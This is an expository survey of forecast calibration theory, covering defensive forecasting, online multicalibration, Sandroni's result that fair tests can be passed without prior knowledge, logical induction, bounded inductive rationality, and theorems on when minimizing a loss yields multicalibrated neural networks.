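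A forecast can be calibrated and still miss simple patterns, and checking every second day, which worked for the alternating weather earlier, may not reveal them. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days, and the forecast is always 0.5. It rains on half of the odd days and half of the even days, but it always rains after two dry days. A checking rule selects days based on what has happened so far, such as whether the last two days were dry. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any list of such rules, even an infinite one, a randomized forecaster can be calibrated on the days that each rule selects. Dwork and colleagues regard this as the counterpart of multicalibration for infinite sequences. The list may include every rule that a computer program could carry out, but Lehrer notes in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that no program can then produce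 the forecasts.

### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can do without randomness if the tests vary continuously with the forecast. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method, called defensive forecasting, in 2005. The forecaster looks for a probability at which the sceptic's next bet gains nothing. (Logical induction has a similar picture, with traders who bet against market prices.)

A single test gives the error on day t a weight c(p) between −1 and 1. The weight may depend on anything known before the outcome, and it varies continuously with the forecast p. G is the total weighted error over all earlier days. The forecaster passes if G stays small compared with the number of days.

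Now imagine a sceptic who stakes S(p) = G c(p) on the next outcome and so gains S(p)(y − p). The forecaster chooses p as follows:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The sceptic gains nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The sceptic gains S(1)(y − 1), which is 0 if it rains and negative if it doesn't.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. The sceptic gains S(0)y, which is negative if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

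One of these cases must apply, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The square of the new total error is then

(G + c(p)(y − p))² = G² + 2G c(p)(y − p) + c(p)²(y − p)² ≤ G² + 1.

The middle term is twice the sceptic's gain, so it is never positive, and the last term is at most 1. After T days, the total error is therefore at most √T, and the average error is at most 1/√T. After 10,000 days, the average error is at most 0.01, whatever the weather.

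With only one test, the forecasts can be absurd. If the weight is always 1, the test only compares the number of rainy days with the sum of the forecasts, so the forecaster announces 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low in total and 0% whenever they have been too high. To pass n tests at once, the forecaster adds up the stakes G c(p) for all of them and applies the same three cases to the sum. The sum of the squared totals grows by at most n a day, so after T days the average error on each test is at most √(n/T).

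Defensive forecasting doesn't work against a test whose weight jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.5, because no forecast p makes the stake zero. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, a defensive forecaster may alternate between forecasts such as 0.499, followed by rain, and 0.501, followed by a dry day. A test whose weight changes gradually gives the rainy and dry days nearly the same weight, so their errors cancel. The method therefore ensures calibration across groups of nearby forecasts, but not at each exact value.

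### Online multicalibration

In April 2026, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, showed how to turn a standard kind of learning algorithm into a multicalibrated forecaster for any class of bounded tests. The tests need not be continuous, and the outcome may be a list of numbers instead of a single yes or no. Each day has three steps:

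1. The learning algorithm uses past errors to choose a test h, which may be a weighted mixture of tests in the class.
2. The forecaster finds a probability distribution over forecasts for which the expected value of h(x, p)(y − p) is at most a small ε, whatever the outcome y turns out to be, and draws the forecast from it.
3. After the outcome, the learning algorithm receives the expected weighted error of every test for that day, which counts as the test's gain.

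The learning algorithm's regret is the total gain of the best single test, chosen in hindsight, minus the total gain of the algorithm's own choices. Step 2 keeps the gain from those choices below the sum of the daily ε's. So no test can have a total error greater than the regret plus that sum, which completes the proof. If the class contains the negative of each test, the bound covers errors in both directions.

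Step 2 is easy for rain forecasts. Either one of the three cases of defensive forecasting applies, or the weight jumps past zero somewhere. If it jumps, the forecaster can randomize between two forecasts on either side of the jump, as with 0.499 and 0.5.

Farina and Perdomo handle n tests with a learning algorithm called Hedge, which multiplies each test's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that test's latest gain. The total error after T days is at most about √(T log n). With a million tests and a million days, the average error is at most about 0.004, ignoring constants. Defensive forecasting's bound of √(n/T) would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

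The computation on day t takes time polynomial in n and in the number of coordinates of the outcome, multiplied by log t. This is feasible for a million tests but not for the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of 100 features. Some infinite classes are also feasible because their structure is simple. To cover all polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients, the learning algorithm can adjust the coefficients by gradient descent, and the error still grows like √T. In general, the method needs an efficient learning algorithm for the class of tests, much as the audit did when the cases came from a fixed distribution.

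Farina and Perdomo also proved a converse, that any efficient algorithm for online multicalibration gives an efficient way to carry out step 2. They showed that defensive forecasting is essentially a special case of their method. A faster solution to step 2 reduces the running time of an earlier algorithm by Noarov, Ramalingam, Roth and Xie from at least about T³ to about T over T days.

The reduction also works when outcomes arrive late. A doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease may have to see many more patients before learning the first result. Farina and Perdomo combine the method with a learning algorithm that tolerates delays, and obtain a bound on the total error proportional to √(T + D), where D is the sum of the delays. For 10,000 patients, waiting 30 rounds for each result instead of one raises the bound on the average error from about 0.014 to 0.056, again ignoring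 constants.

The √T rate applies to a fixed list of tests. If a forecaster must be right at every predicted value, the reduction gives a total error of about T^(2/3). Reaching an average error of ε then takes about 1/ε³ days, the same rate as under a fixed distribution.

### Tests and distinguishers

A sequence of days happens only once, so there is only one record of forecasts and outcomes. A forecast test passes or fails that record. To be fair, the test must pass nearly every record in which the outcomes were drawn from the forecast probabilities. Dwork and colleagues point out that distinguishers don't have to be fair in this way.

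Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that estimates the outcome rates in two groups and rejects with probability equal to the gap between them. If the real rate is 50% in both groups but a predictor gives 90% for one and 10% for the other, then with enough cases the distinguisher accepts real outcomes almost always and outcomes simulated from the predictions only about 20% of the time, so it can tell the two apart. But it would be a bad forecast test, because if the true rates were 90% and 10%, it would fail even a forecaster who reported them exactly about 80% of the time.

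Multicalibration fits both descriptions. It is equivalent to OI under sample access, with calibration checks in place of the distinguishers, and true probabilities pass these checks. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) defines OI for sequences directly on the record of inputs, forecasts and outcomes. The OI error is the largest average of a(x_t, p_t)(y_t − p_t) over the test functions a in the class. Sequential OI is therefore a forecast test and faces an objection that applies to all such tests.

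### Passing without knowledge

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that a fair test cannot reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the weather in advance also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever sequence of weather occurs.

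The proof uses the same kind of game. If the opponent reveals a plan for choosing the weather, the forecaster can report the plan's probabilities and pass, because the test is fair. Choosing at random among several plans doesn't help the opponent, since the result is another plan with its own probabilities. By the min-max theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without seeing the plan.

Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret does not help either, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test. Setting a pass mark for log loss also does not help, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how random the weather is, and the tester would have to know this beforehand.

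The proof depends on the ignorant forecaster learning each day's outcome before making the next forecast. A predictor that must make forecasts for a new set of patients before seeing any of their outcomes cannot adjust in the same way, so the objection is much weaker for predictors trained once and then tested on new cases.

For sequences, though, the objection is serious. Vovk and Shafer conclude that we can make any process look random in whatever respect we specify. Foster and Vohra see the theorem as evidence against the idea that data alone can verify a theory. They contrast calibration, which only requires that past forecasts eventually agree with what happened, with a stronger property called merging, which guarantees that forecasts will agree with what happens next.

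Some tests avoid Sandroni's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. One kind requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory, including what the forecasts would have been if the weather had turned out differently. Olszewski and Sandroni found a test of this kind that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but it may take an extremely long time to fail one. Sandroni's conclusion holds again if the tester sees only the forecasts actually made. The two kinds of tester resemble auditors who can query a program and auditors who have only its past predictions.

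Comparing forecasters with each other can also help expose ignorance. Feinberg and Stewart test whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days picked out by the other forecasters' predictions. If one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival can't be sure of passing.

### Limits on computing power

Sandroni's proof puts no limit on how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a fair test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record. An ignorant forecaster must solve very hard problems to always pass it. They explain the idea in a 2006 version of the paper with a test based on factoring.

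In the factoring test, the tester interprets the outcomes as bits that encode a number m and then a candidate list of its prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the successive bits of the list, and fails the forecaster if the product is below, say, 0.05.

For any m, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time, because they fail only if the correct factorization appears when its true probability given m was below 0.05. An ignorant forecaster, however, has to pass on every sequence, including the one that lists the factors of m correctly, so they must give those factors a probability of at least 0.05. Anyone could then factor m by drawing bits from the forecaster's probabilities, which would take about 20 attempts on average. There is no publicly known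 way to factor large numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer.

A more elaborate test uses records of a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier that a statement is true. An ignorant forecaster who could always pass this test could solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms.

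That conclusion is too strong, because the factoring test detects a lack of computing power, not a lack of knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra describe a world in which Nature picks two large primes at random and outputs their product, followed by the primes. A forecaster who knows exactly how this world works but cannot factor large numbers gives the correct primes a tiny probability and fails, just as an ignorant forecaster with the same limitation does. To pass, a forecaster must be able to factor the product or have seen the primes in advance.

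Multicalibration also differs from the factoring test in that its test functions must set the weight on each error before the outcome is known, whereas the factoring test is applied after the factors have appeared, when checking them is easy. If the list of multicalibration tests is short enough to run through every day, the algorithms of Collina and colleagues and of Farina and Perdomo pass all of them efficiently on every sequence, with no prior knowledge. So there are fair tests that no efficient forecaster can pass without prior knowledge, but multicalibration for a class of manageable size is not one of them.

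A good record on such tests is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster understood the weather at the start, but it is still useful to people who rely on the forecasts. The earlier proof that calibrated multiaccuracy keeps squared loss close to that of the best rule in the class uses only algebra, so it also holds for averages over any record. If a rule in the class based on humidity would have forecast the rain well, then a forecaster who began in ignorance but passed the tests forecast it nearly as well over the whole record.

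## The formal comparison with logical induction

An online forecaster can keep its average error small on every test in a manageable list if it learns the outcomes in time. Garrabrant and colleagues set a harder task, in which the forecaster must assign a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language, although the proofs that settle these sentences may arrive very late or never. The tests include every betting strategy that a polynomial-time program can produce.

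### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, the forecaster sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price serves as the forecaster's probability that the sentence is true. If the price is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell a share in the sentence for 75 cents. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

A deductive process gradually reveals which sentences are true. On day n it outputs a finite set D_n of sentences, including all those from earlier days. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Some sentences are never settled, because the axioms neither prove nor refute them.

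A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each sentence as a function of all prices so far, including that day's. This function must be continuous, for the same reason that defensive forecasting needed continuous tests. Arithmetic can describe programs, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentence states that its own price today is below 0.5. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could profit at any price by buying this sentence when its price is below 0.5 and selling it otherwise.

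The value of a trader's holdings depends on which undecided sentences are true, so we calculate that value under every assignment of "true" and "false" that agrees with D_n and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

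Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader never risks more than $10, and every share then earns a guaranteed 50 cents. The lower limit rules out strategies such as doubling the stake after every loss, which win only by risking larger and larger sums.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the deductive process shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if it never shows which one.

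The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23.

### Constructing the prices

For one trader and one sentence, the three cases of defensive forecasting give a price at which the trader gains nothing. With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the price of another, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. To show that suitable prices exist, we can define a map that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the trader buys must cost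 $1 and any sentence the trader sells must have a price of 0, so neither trade can make money, whichever sentences are true.

The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1.

To handle all traders, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists every efficient trader by pairing each program with a polynomial time limit. It makes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, scaling down any trade that might overspend. The combined trader then gives weight 2^(−k−b) to the version of trader k with budget b, and trader k starts only on day k. Since that version can lose at most b dollars, all versions together can lose at most

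Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

If some efficient trader exploited the market, a version of it with a large enough budget would too. That version's weighted gains would have no upper limit, and the others could together lose at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would have no upper limit either. But the prices keep those gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The same sum shows how weak the guarantee is at any given time. A version with weight 2^(−k−b) could gain up to 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars before the combined trader's gain reached $1. If the trader is twentieth on the list and has a budget of $10, that is about $3.2 billion.

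The logical induction algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that its probability updates are not very transparent. The audit-and-update algorithm is easier to follow because each correction responds to a particular failed test.

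No program can compute a general bound on how long a logical inductor takes to learn which sentences are provable. Suppose one could compute, for each sentence and each threshold below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to a limit below 1, so it would be below some threshold after the day computed for that threshold. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a price. No program can decide this for a theory as expressive as Peano arithmetic.

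### Calibration and bias

The calibration theorems concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …. A program must be able to write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, and the axioms must prove or refute each sentence. The theorems compare the price of φₙ on day n with its truth value yₙ, 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Each day on which the price lies between 0.79 and 0.81 counts toward the fraction of true sentences, but days with prices near the ends of the interval count only partly. If the total weight of these days is infinite, the fraction comes arbitrarily close to the interval infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit lies in the interval.

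Garrabrant and colleagues use clusters of sentences to show why they cannot promise more. The clusters contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But each completed cluster makes up about 90% of the sentences so far. After a true cluster, at least 90% of the sentences priced at 0.5 have been true, and the next false cluster reduces that share to about 10% or less.

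Calibration is a special case of a theorem about bias. Let wₙ be weights between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum, where an efficient program can write wₙ as a continuous function of the prices so far. The bias after n days is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where Pᵢ(φᵢ) is the price of φᵢ on day i and both sums run from 1 to n. What a logical inductor guarantees depends on the sequence and the weights:

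- For any such weights, the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges, it converges to 0.
- The bias does converge to 0 if there is timely feedback. This means that the weights are positive only on certain days, spaced so that an efficient program can compute the truth value of each chosen sentence before the next chosen day.
- The prices themselves converge to p if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. This means that for all such weights, the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p.

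The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, because the fraction of true sentences keeps rising and falling. A more general theorem covers them by considering only weights spread thinly enough that earlier sentences are decided before much new weight accumulates. By that theorem, the prices converge to 0.5 if the digits of π that determine the clusters are unpredictable.

### Distant digits of π

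The digits of π are a poor example of an unpredictable sequence, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n. The true statements of the form "the nth digit of π is d" therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such sequence, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are.

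They therefore use digits much further out. The Ackermann function A(n, n) takes the values 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and A(4, 4) has far too many digits to write down. Let φₙ be the sentence "digit number A(n, n) of π is 7". The sentence is short, and a long enough calculation would settle it. If no efficient weighting can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, so the price of φₙ on day n converges to 0.1. The price of each individual sentence still moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles it.

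Nobody has proved that these digits of π are unpredictable. The theorem describes what a logical inductor does if they are.

To see why the price must converge to 0.1, suppose that it falls below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a full share when the price is 6 cents or less, reduce the order steadily as the price rises, and buy nothing at 8 cents or more. To limit risk, the trader holds at most one share in total on sentences that may still be open. It checks whether old sentences have been settled by running the deductive process for a limited time each day.

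These purchases are themselves a weighting of the kind in the definition of pseudorandomness, so about a tenth of the shares pay out. Each share costs at most 8 cents and returns 10 cents on average. Once the fraction of winning shares has come within 0.01 of 0.1, the trader's holdings are worth at least

−1 + 0.01 × (number of shares bought)

dollars, where the −1 allows for the open shares. After 10,000 shares this is at least $99, and it grows without limit because the trader keeps finding low prices. The trader therefore exploits the market. If the price were too high infinitely often, a trader could make money by selling instead.

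### From traders to test functions

None of the papers discussed so far formally reduces logical induction to multicalibration or OI, or the reverse. The comparisons that follow are inferences from the definitions and theorems, not published results.

A trader who buys c shares at price p gains c(y − p) when the sentence settles, which is also the weighted error for a test function with weight c. In the π example, the trader's purchases correspond to a test function that is 1 when the prediction is at most 0.06 and falls to 0 at 0.08. If a test's average weighted error converges to some β > 0, its total weighted error grows like βn. So when outcomes arrive promptly, a trader who buys the test's weight in shares each day has limited losses and unlimited gains. When outcomes arrive late, the trader has to limit the number of open shares, as in the example.

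The two standards still differ. A trader whose total gain grows like the logarithm of n would have about $14 after a million days. That is an average error of 0.000014, which any ordinary tolerance would allow. But a logical inductor must prevent this gain because it grows without limit. Conversely, a test can show a large average error at many dates without giving a trader a safe profit. In the cluster example, a trader who buys at 0.5 every day gains a lot during true clusters and loses even more during later false ones.

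| | Logical induction | OI and multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecasts concern | Every sentence, including some that never settle | Outcomes of cases from a fixed distribution, or of successive days |
| What a tester can use | All prices so far, through a continuous function | The case and outcome, and at higher levels of access one prediction, any prediction or the code |
| Which tests count | Every polynomial-time trader | A fixed class |
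| Guarantee | No unlimited gain with limited loss | Average error or advantage of at most a chosen ε |
| Error rate | No general computable bound | Explicit, such as about 1/ε³ cases for multicalibration |
| Running time | Finite but impractical | Polynomial for many classes, if the audit is efficient |
| Coherence among related forecasts | Learned over time, and exact in the limit | Only as far as the tests check it |

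The main advantage of OI and multicalibration is that their guarantees apply after a known amount of data and computation, whereas the logical induction criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. A hospital can train a predictor once, check its tolerance on a sample and use it for new patients without waiting for their outcomes.

In exchange, a logical inductor eventually corrects errors that a fixed tolerance would allow. Suppose a predictor gives 0.1 to most statements about distant digits of π but 0.6 to 2% of them. Its calibration error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.01. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake, however rare it becomes, because a trader could sell at 0.6 each time and gain about 50 cents per sale on average. A logical inductor also eventually corrects bias on small groups, because the formula for bias divides by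 the total weight of the chosen sentences. A subsequence containing only sentences 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on therefore counts as much as the whole sequence, whereas the averaged definition of multicalibration would give it less weight.

Online multicalibration is closest to logical induction's theorem on timely feedback. In both, the average weighted error converges to 0 when each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Farina and Perdomo's bound for delayed outcomes would be useless for digits that take Ackermann time to compute. Logical induction can handle such delays because it sets no deadline for the traders' gains. Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators are also judged by every polynomial-time test, but their guarantee is an average over a distribution of cases of each size.

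Another difference is how related forecasts fit together. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms can prove this for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. A logical inductor learns to give the three possible outputs for input n prices that sum to nearly 1 by day n, even if running the program would take much longer. If the prices summed to 0.9, a trader could buy all three shares for 90 cents and eventually hold shares worth $1. The same holds for any linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can write down. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to sum to about 3. In the limit, the prices obey all the ordinary rules of probability.

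Multicalibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a predictor answers two questions each morning at dawn, whether it will rain that day and whether it will rain before noon. Half of all days are cloudy at dawn, and on half of each kind the air pressure is falling. The true probabilities and the forecasts are as follows:

| Day | True chance of rain | Forecast of rain | True chance before noon | Forecast before noon |
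|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, pressure falling | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cloudy, pressure steady | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clear, pressure falling | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clear, pressure steady | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The forecasts are calibrated for each question, so they are multicalibrated for tests that see only the question and the forecast. Yet on a cloudy day with steady pressure, the predictor assigns a higher probability to rain before noon than to rain at any time. If these probabilities were market prices, a trader could sell a share in rain before noon for 50 cents and buy one in rain at any time for 30 cents. The trader is sure to keep the 20 cents, because the second share pays out whenever the first does.

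A distinguisher with oracle access can make the same comparison by querying the forecast for the other question. When the forecast for rain before noon is higher than the forecast for rain, the distinguisher gives weight −1 to the question about rain before noon and +1 to the question about rain. On cloudy days with steady pressure, the weighted errors are 0.3 and 0. Each question on these days makes up an eighth of all cases, so the average weighted error is about 0.04, and the predictor fails at any smaller tolerance. OI can therefore enforce some coherence, but only if the class contains distinguishers that test for it. A predictor may also have to be much larger to pass when distinguishers can make queries.

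Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest, but do not develop, a variant that resembles OI more closely. Its traders would draw random truth values instead of seeing the prices, and each sentence's price would be its probability of being drawn as true. These draws are effectively simulated outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that the sentences need not be mathematical. Some could describe pixels in a webcam image, so that one market would forecast both proofs and observations.

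### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Traders and test functions both need outcomes that don't depend on whether anyone bets on them. Decision problems often don't provide such outcomes, because an agent who takes one option may never learn what reward another would have given. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a criterion that uses only the rewards an agent receives.

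In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over these tests, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

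Suppose that in round t the agent can take a certain reward of x_t or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises x_t. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can estimate less than x_t in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average and the record rises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. Promises closer to 0.5 push the estimate closer to 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x_t and 0.5 on average. In nearly every round, it must therefore bet on the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and take the certain reward when x_t is above 0.5.

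Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and cannot bid more than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis i in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances sum to infinity over time, so the agent can never permanently ignore one that delivers the rewards it promises. The total overestimate is at most the total allowance, which in this example is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

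Learning can still be extremely slow. After a million rounds, hypothesis number 100 has received an allowance of only about 0.0014. Unless it earns wealth by winning with small bids, it needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds before it can bid 0.5.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If they run in time proportional to g(t), the agent's time can be g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. The agent cannot also run in time proportional to g(t) if there are infinitely many rounds in which it has more than one option and estimates a reward below 1. If it could, some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent does not choose in each of those rounds, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it.

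The criterion also applies when rewards depend on the agent's own program. In one example, the first option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values in advance and always took the better option would contradict itself. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost always, because the hypothesis that recommends it correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 every time.

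Not overestimating is much weaker than calibration. An agent that always bets on the digits of π could alternate between estimates of 0 and 1 and still satisfy this condition. The full criterion is closer to having the lowest loss in a class. If an efficient program can identify an option in each round whose reward is at least some computable amount, the agent receives at least that much on average. But the criterion does not determine how agents behave towards each other. Two of them may learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would receive more in any single round by defecting, while other agents that satisfy it may not.

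Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build such agents by adding randomness to logical inductors. They also leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

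## Theorems on whether minimizing a loss yields predictors that pass

Most predictors in practical use are trained by fixing a hypothesis class, such as neural networks of a certain size, and adjusting the parameters to lower a proper loss. This procedure is simpler than audits, betting markets and auctions, which all react to particular tests, traders or hypotheses, and it makes no reference to groups or distinguishers. The resulting predictor can still pass a large class of tests, but only if the hypothesis class is rich enough and the loss is close to its minimum.

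### Logistic regression can be miscalibrated

Logistic regression on a single number x predicts p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx−b)), with w and b chosen to minimize log loss. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claimed that this method gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimizes log loss directly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half of the cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

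The best logistic curve has b = 0 and w of about 1.45. It predicts 0.67 at x = 0.5, where half of the cases have outcome 1, and 0.90 at x = 1.5, where all of them do. Each prediction belongs to a single value of x, so these errors cannot cancel, and the predictor is not calibrated. Setting w = 0 would give the constant 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best curve. Minimizing the loss therefore selects an uncalibrated predictor even though the class contains a calibrated one.

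The best curve does pass two tests. At the minimum, small changes in b and w have no first-order effect on the loss, so E[y − p(x)] = 0 and E[x(y − p(x))] = 0. For the same reason, logistic regression on any list of features is multiaccurate for those features. Passing tests that depend on the prediction would require a curve of a different shape, which the hypothesis class does not contain.

### Why most sizes of network pass

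Neural networks are more flexible, because a slightly larger network can compute a corrected version of a smaller one. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) bases a theorem on this fact. A network's size is its number of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with 0. The tests are all the functions with values from −1 to 1 that a network of size k can compute from the case and the prediction.

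For any k and any α > 0, the theorem applies to every network size n, with at most (k + 2)/α exceptions. At each size where it applies, every network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest for that size is multicalibrated for the tests, with tolerance √(α + ε).

To prove it, let L(n) be the lowest squared loss at size n, and suppose that a network f of size n has a loss of at most L(n) + ε but fails some test c with a weighted error of β. Adding βc to the predictions and clipping the result lowers the loss by at least β², as in the audit-and-update algorithm. The corrected predictor is itself a network with n + k + 2 nodes, of which n compute f, k compute c and two do the clipping. Its loss cannot be below L(n + k + 2), so

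β² ≤ L(n) − L(n + k + 2) + ε.

If adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best possible loss by at most α, then the error β is at most √(α + ε).

We call a size bad if adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best loss by more than α. For k = 100 and α = 0.01, one sequence of sizes is 5, 107, 209 and so on, in steps of 102. The best loss along this sequence starts at no more than 1, never rises and never goes below 0, so it can fall by more than 0.01 at most 100 times. There are 102 such sequences, one for each remainder after division by 102, so there are at most 10,200 bad sizes. The table shows how the bound changes with k and α when ε is negligible.

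| Size of the tests, k | α | Most bad sizes possible | Guaranteed error at other sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,200 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1,020,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,200 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100,020,000 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.1 is a weak guarantee. It allows predictions to be off by 0.2 on average for half of the population, and it gives no guarantee for groups that make up less than a tenth of it. An error of 0.01 is more useful, but it allows about a million bad sizes. The theorem does not identify them, so they could include every size below a million nodes. Błasiok and colleagues suggest treating the size as partly random, since engineers choose it for unrelated reasons. If someone picked a size at random from the first ten million, the chance of picking a bad one would be at most about 10%.

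The theorem does not assume realizability, so nature's probabilities p* may be far too complex for any network of size n to approximate, and the best network may have a much higher loss than p*. The result also extends to log loss and other common proper losses. It is surprising because of omniprediction. A multicalibrated predictor supports near best-in-class decisions for a whole family of convex losses, so at any size that is not bad, minimizing one loss also provides good decisions for the others, compared with what much smaller networks could achieve.

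The proof uses only the fact that corrections fit into a slightly larger member of the same family, so it also applies to decision trees and other families with this property. But no known efficient method provably minimizes squared loss over decision trees. Linear models have efficient methods but cannot express the corrections. Błasiok and colleagues leave open whether any family can express the corrections and also has an efficient method for provably minimizing the loss.

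### Bad sizes and how to avoid them

Some families have many bad sizes. Błasiok and colleagues study juntas, functions that depend on only a few of the available features. The size of a junta is the number of features it uses. Suppose the outcome is the majority of three fair bits, and a predictor uses only the first two. A test that gives weight +1 when the third bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0 has a weighted error of 1/4, because the outcome is 1 three quarters of the time when the third bit is 1 and one quarter of the time when it is 0. The prediction does not depend on the third bit, so it cannot reduce this error.

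The same happens with more bits. If the outcome is the majority of m bits and a predictor ignores k of them (with m and k odd), the majority of the ignored bits is a test with a weighted error greater than

(1/π) √(k/m).

For tests that use up to 100 features and an error of 0.1, the construction takes the majority of 1,003 bits. Every predictor that uses 904 bits or fewer fails, so all 905 sizes from 0 through 904 are bad. The general upper bound for juntas is 10,000 bad sizes. For other values of k and α, at least k/(6π²α) sizes can be bad, so the upper bound of k/α is right up to a constant factor.

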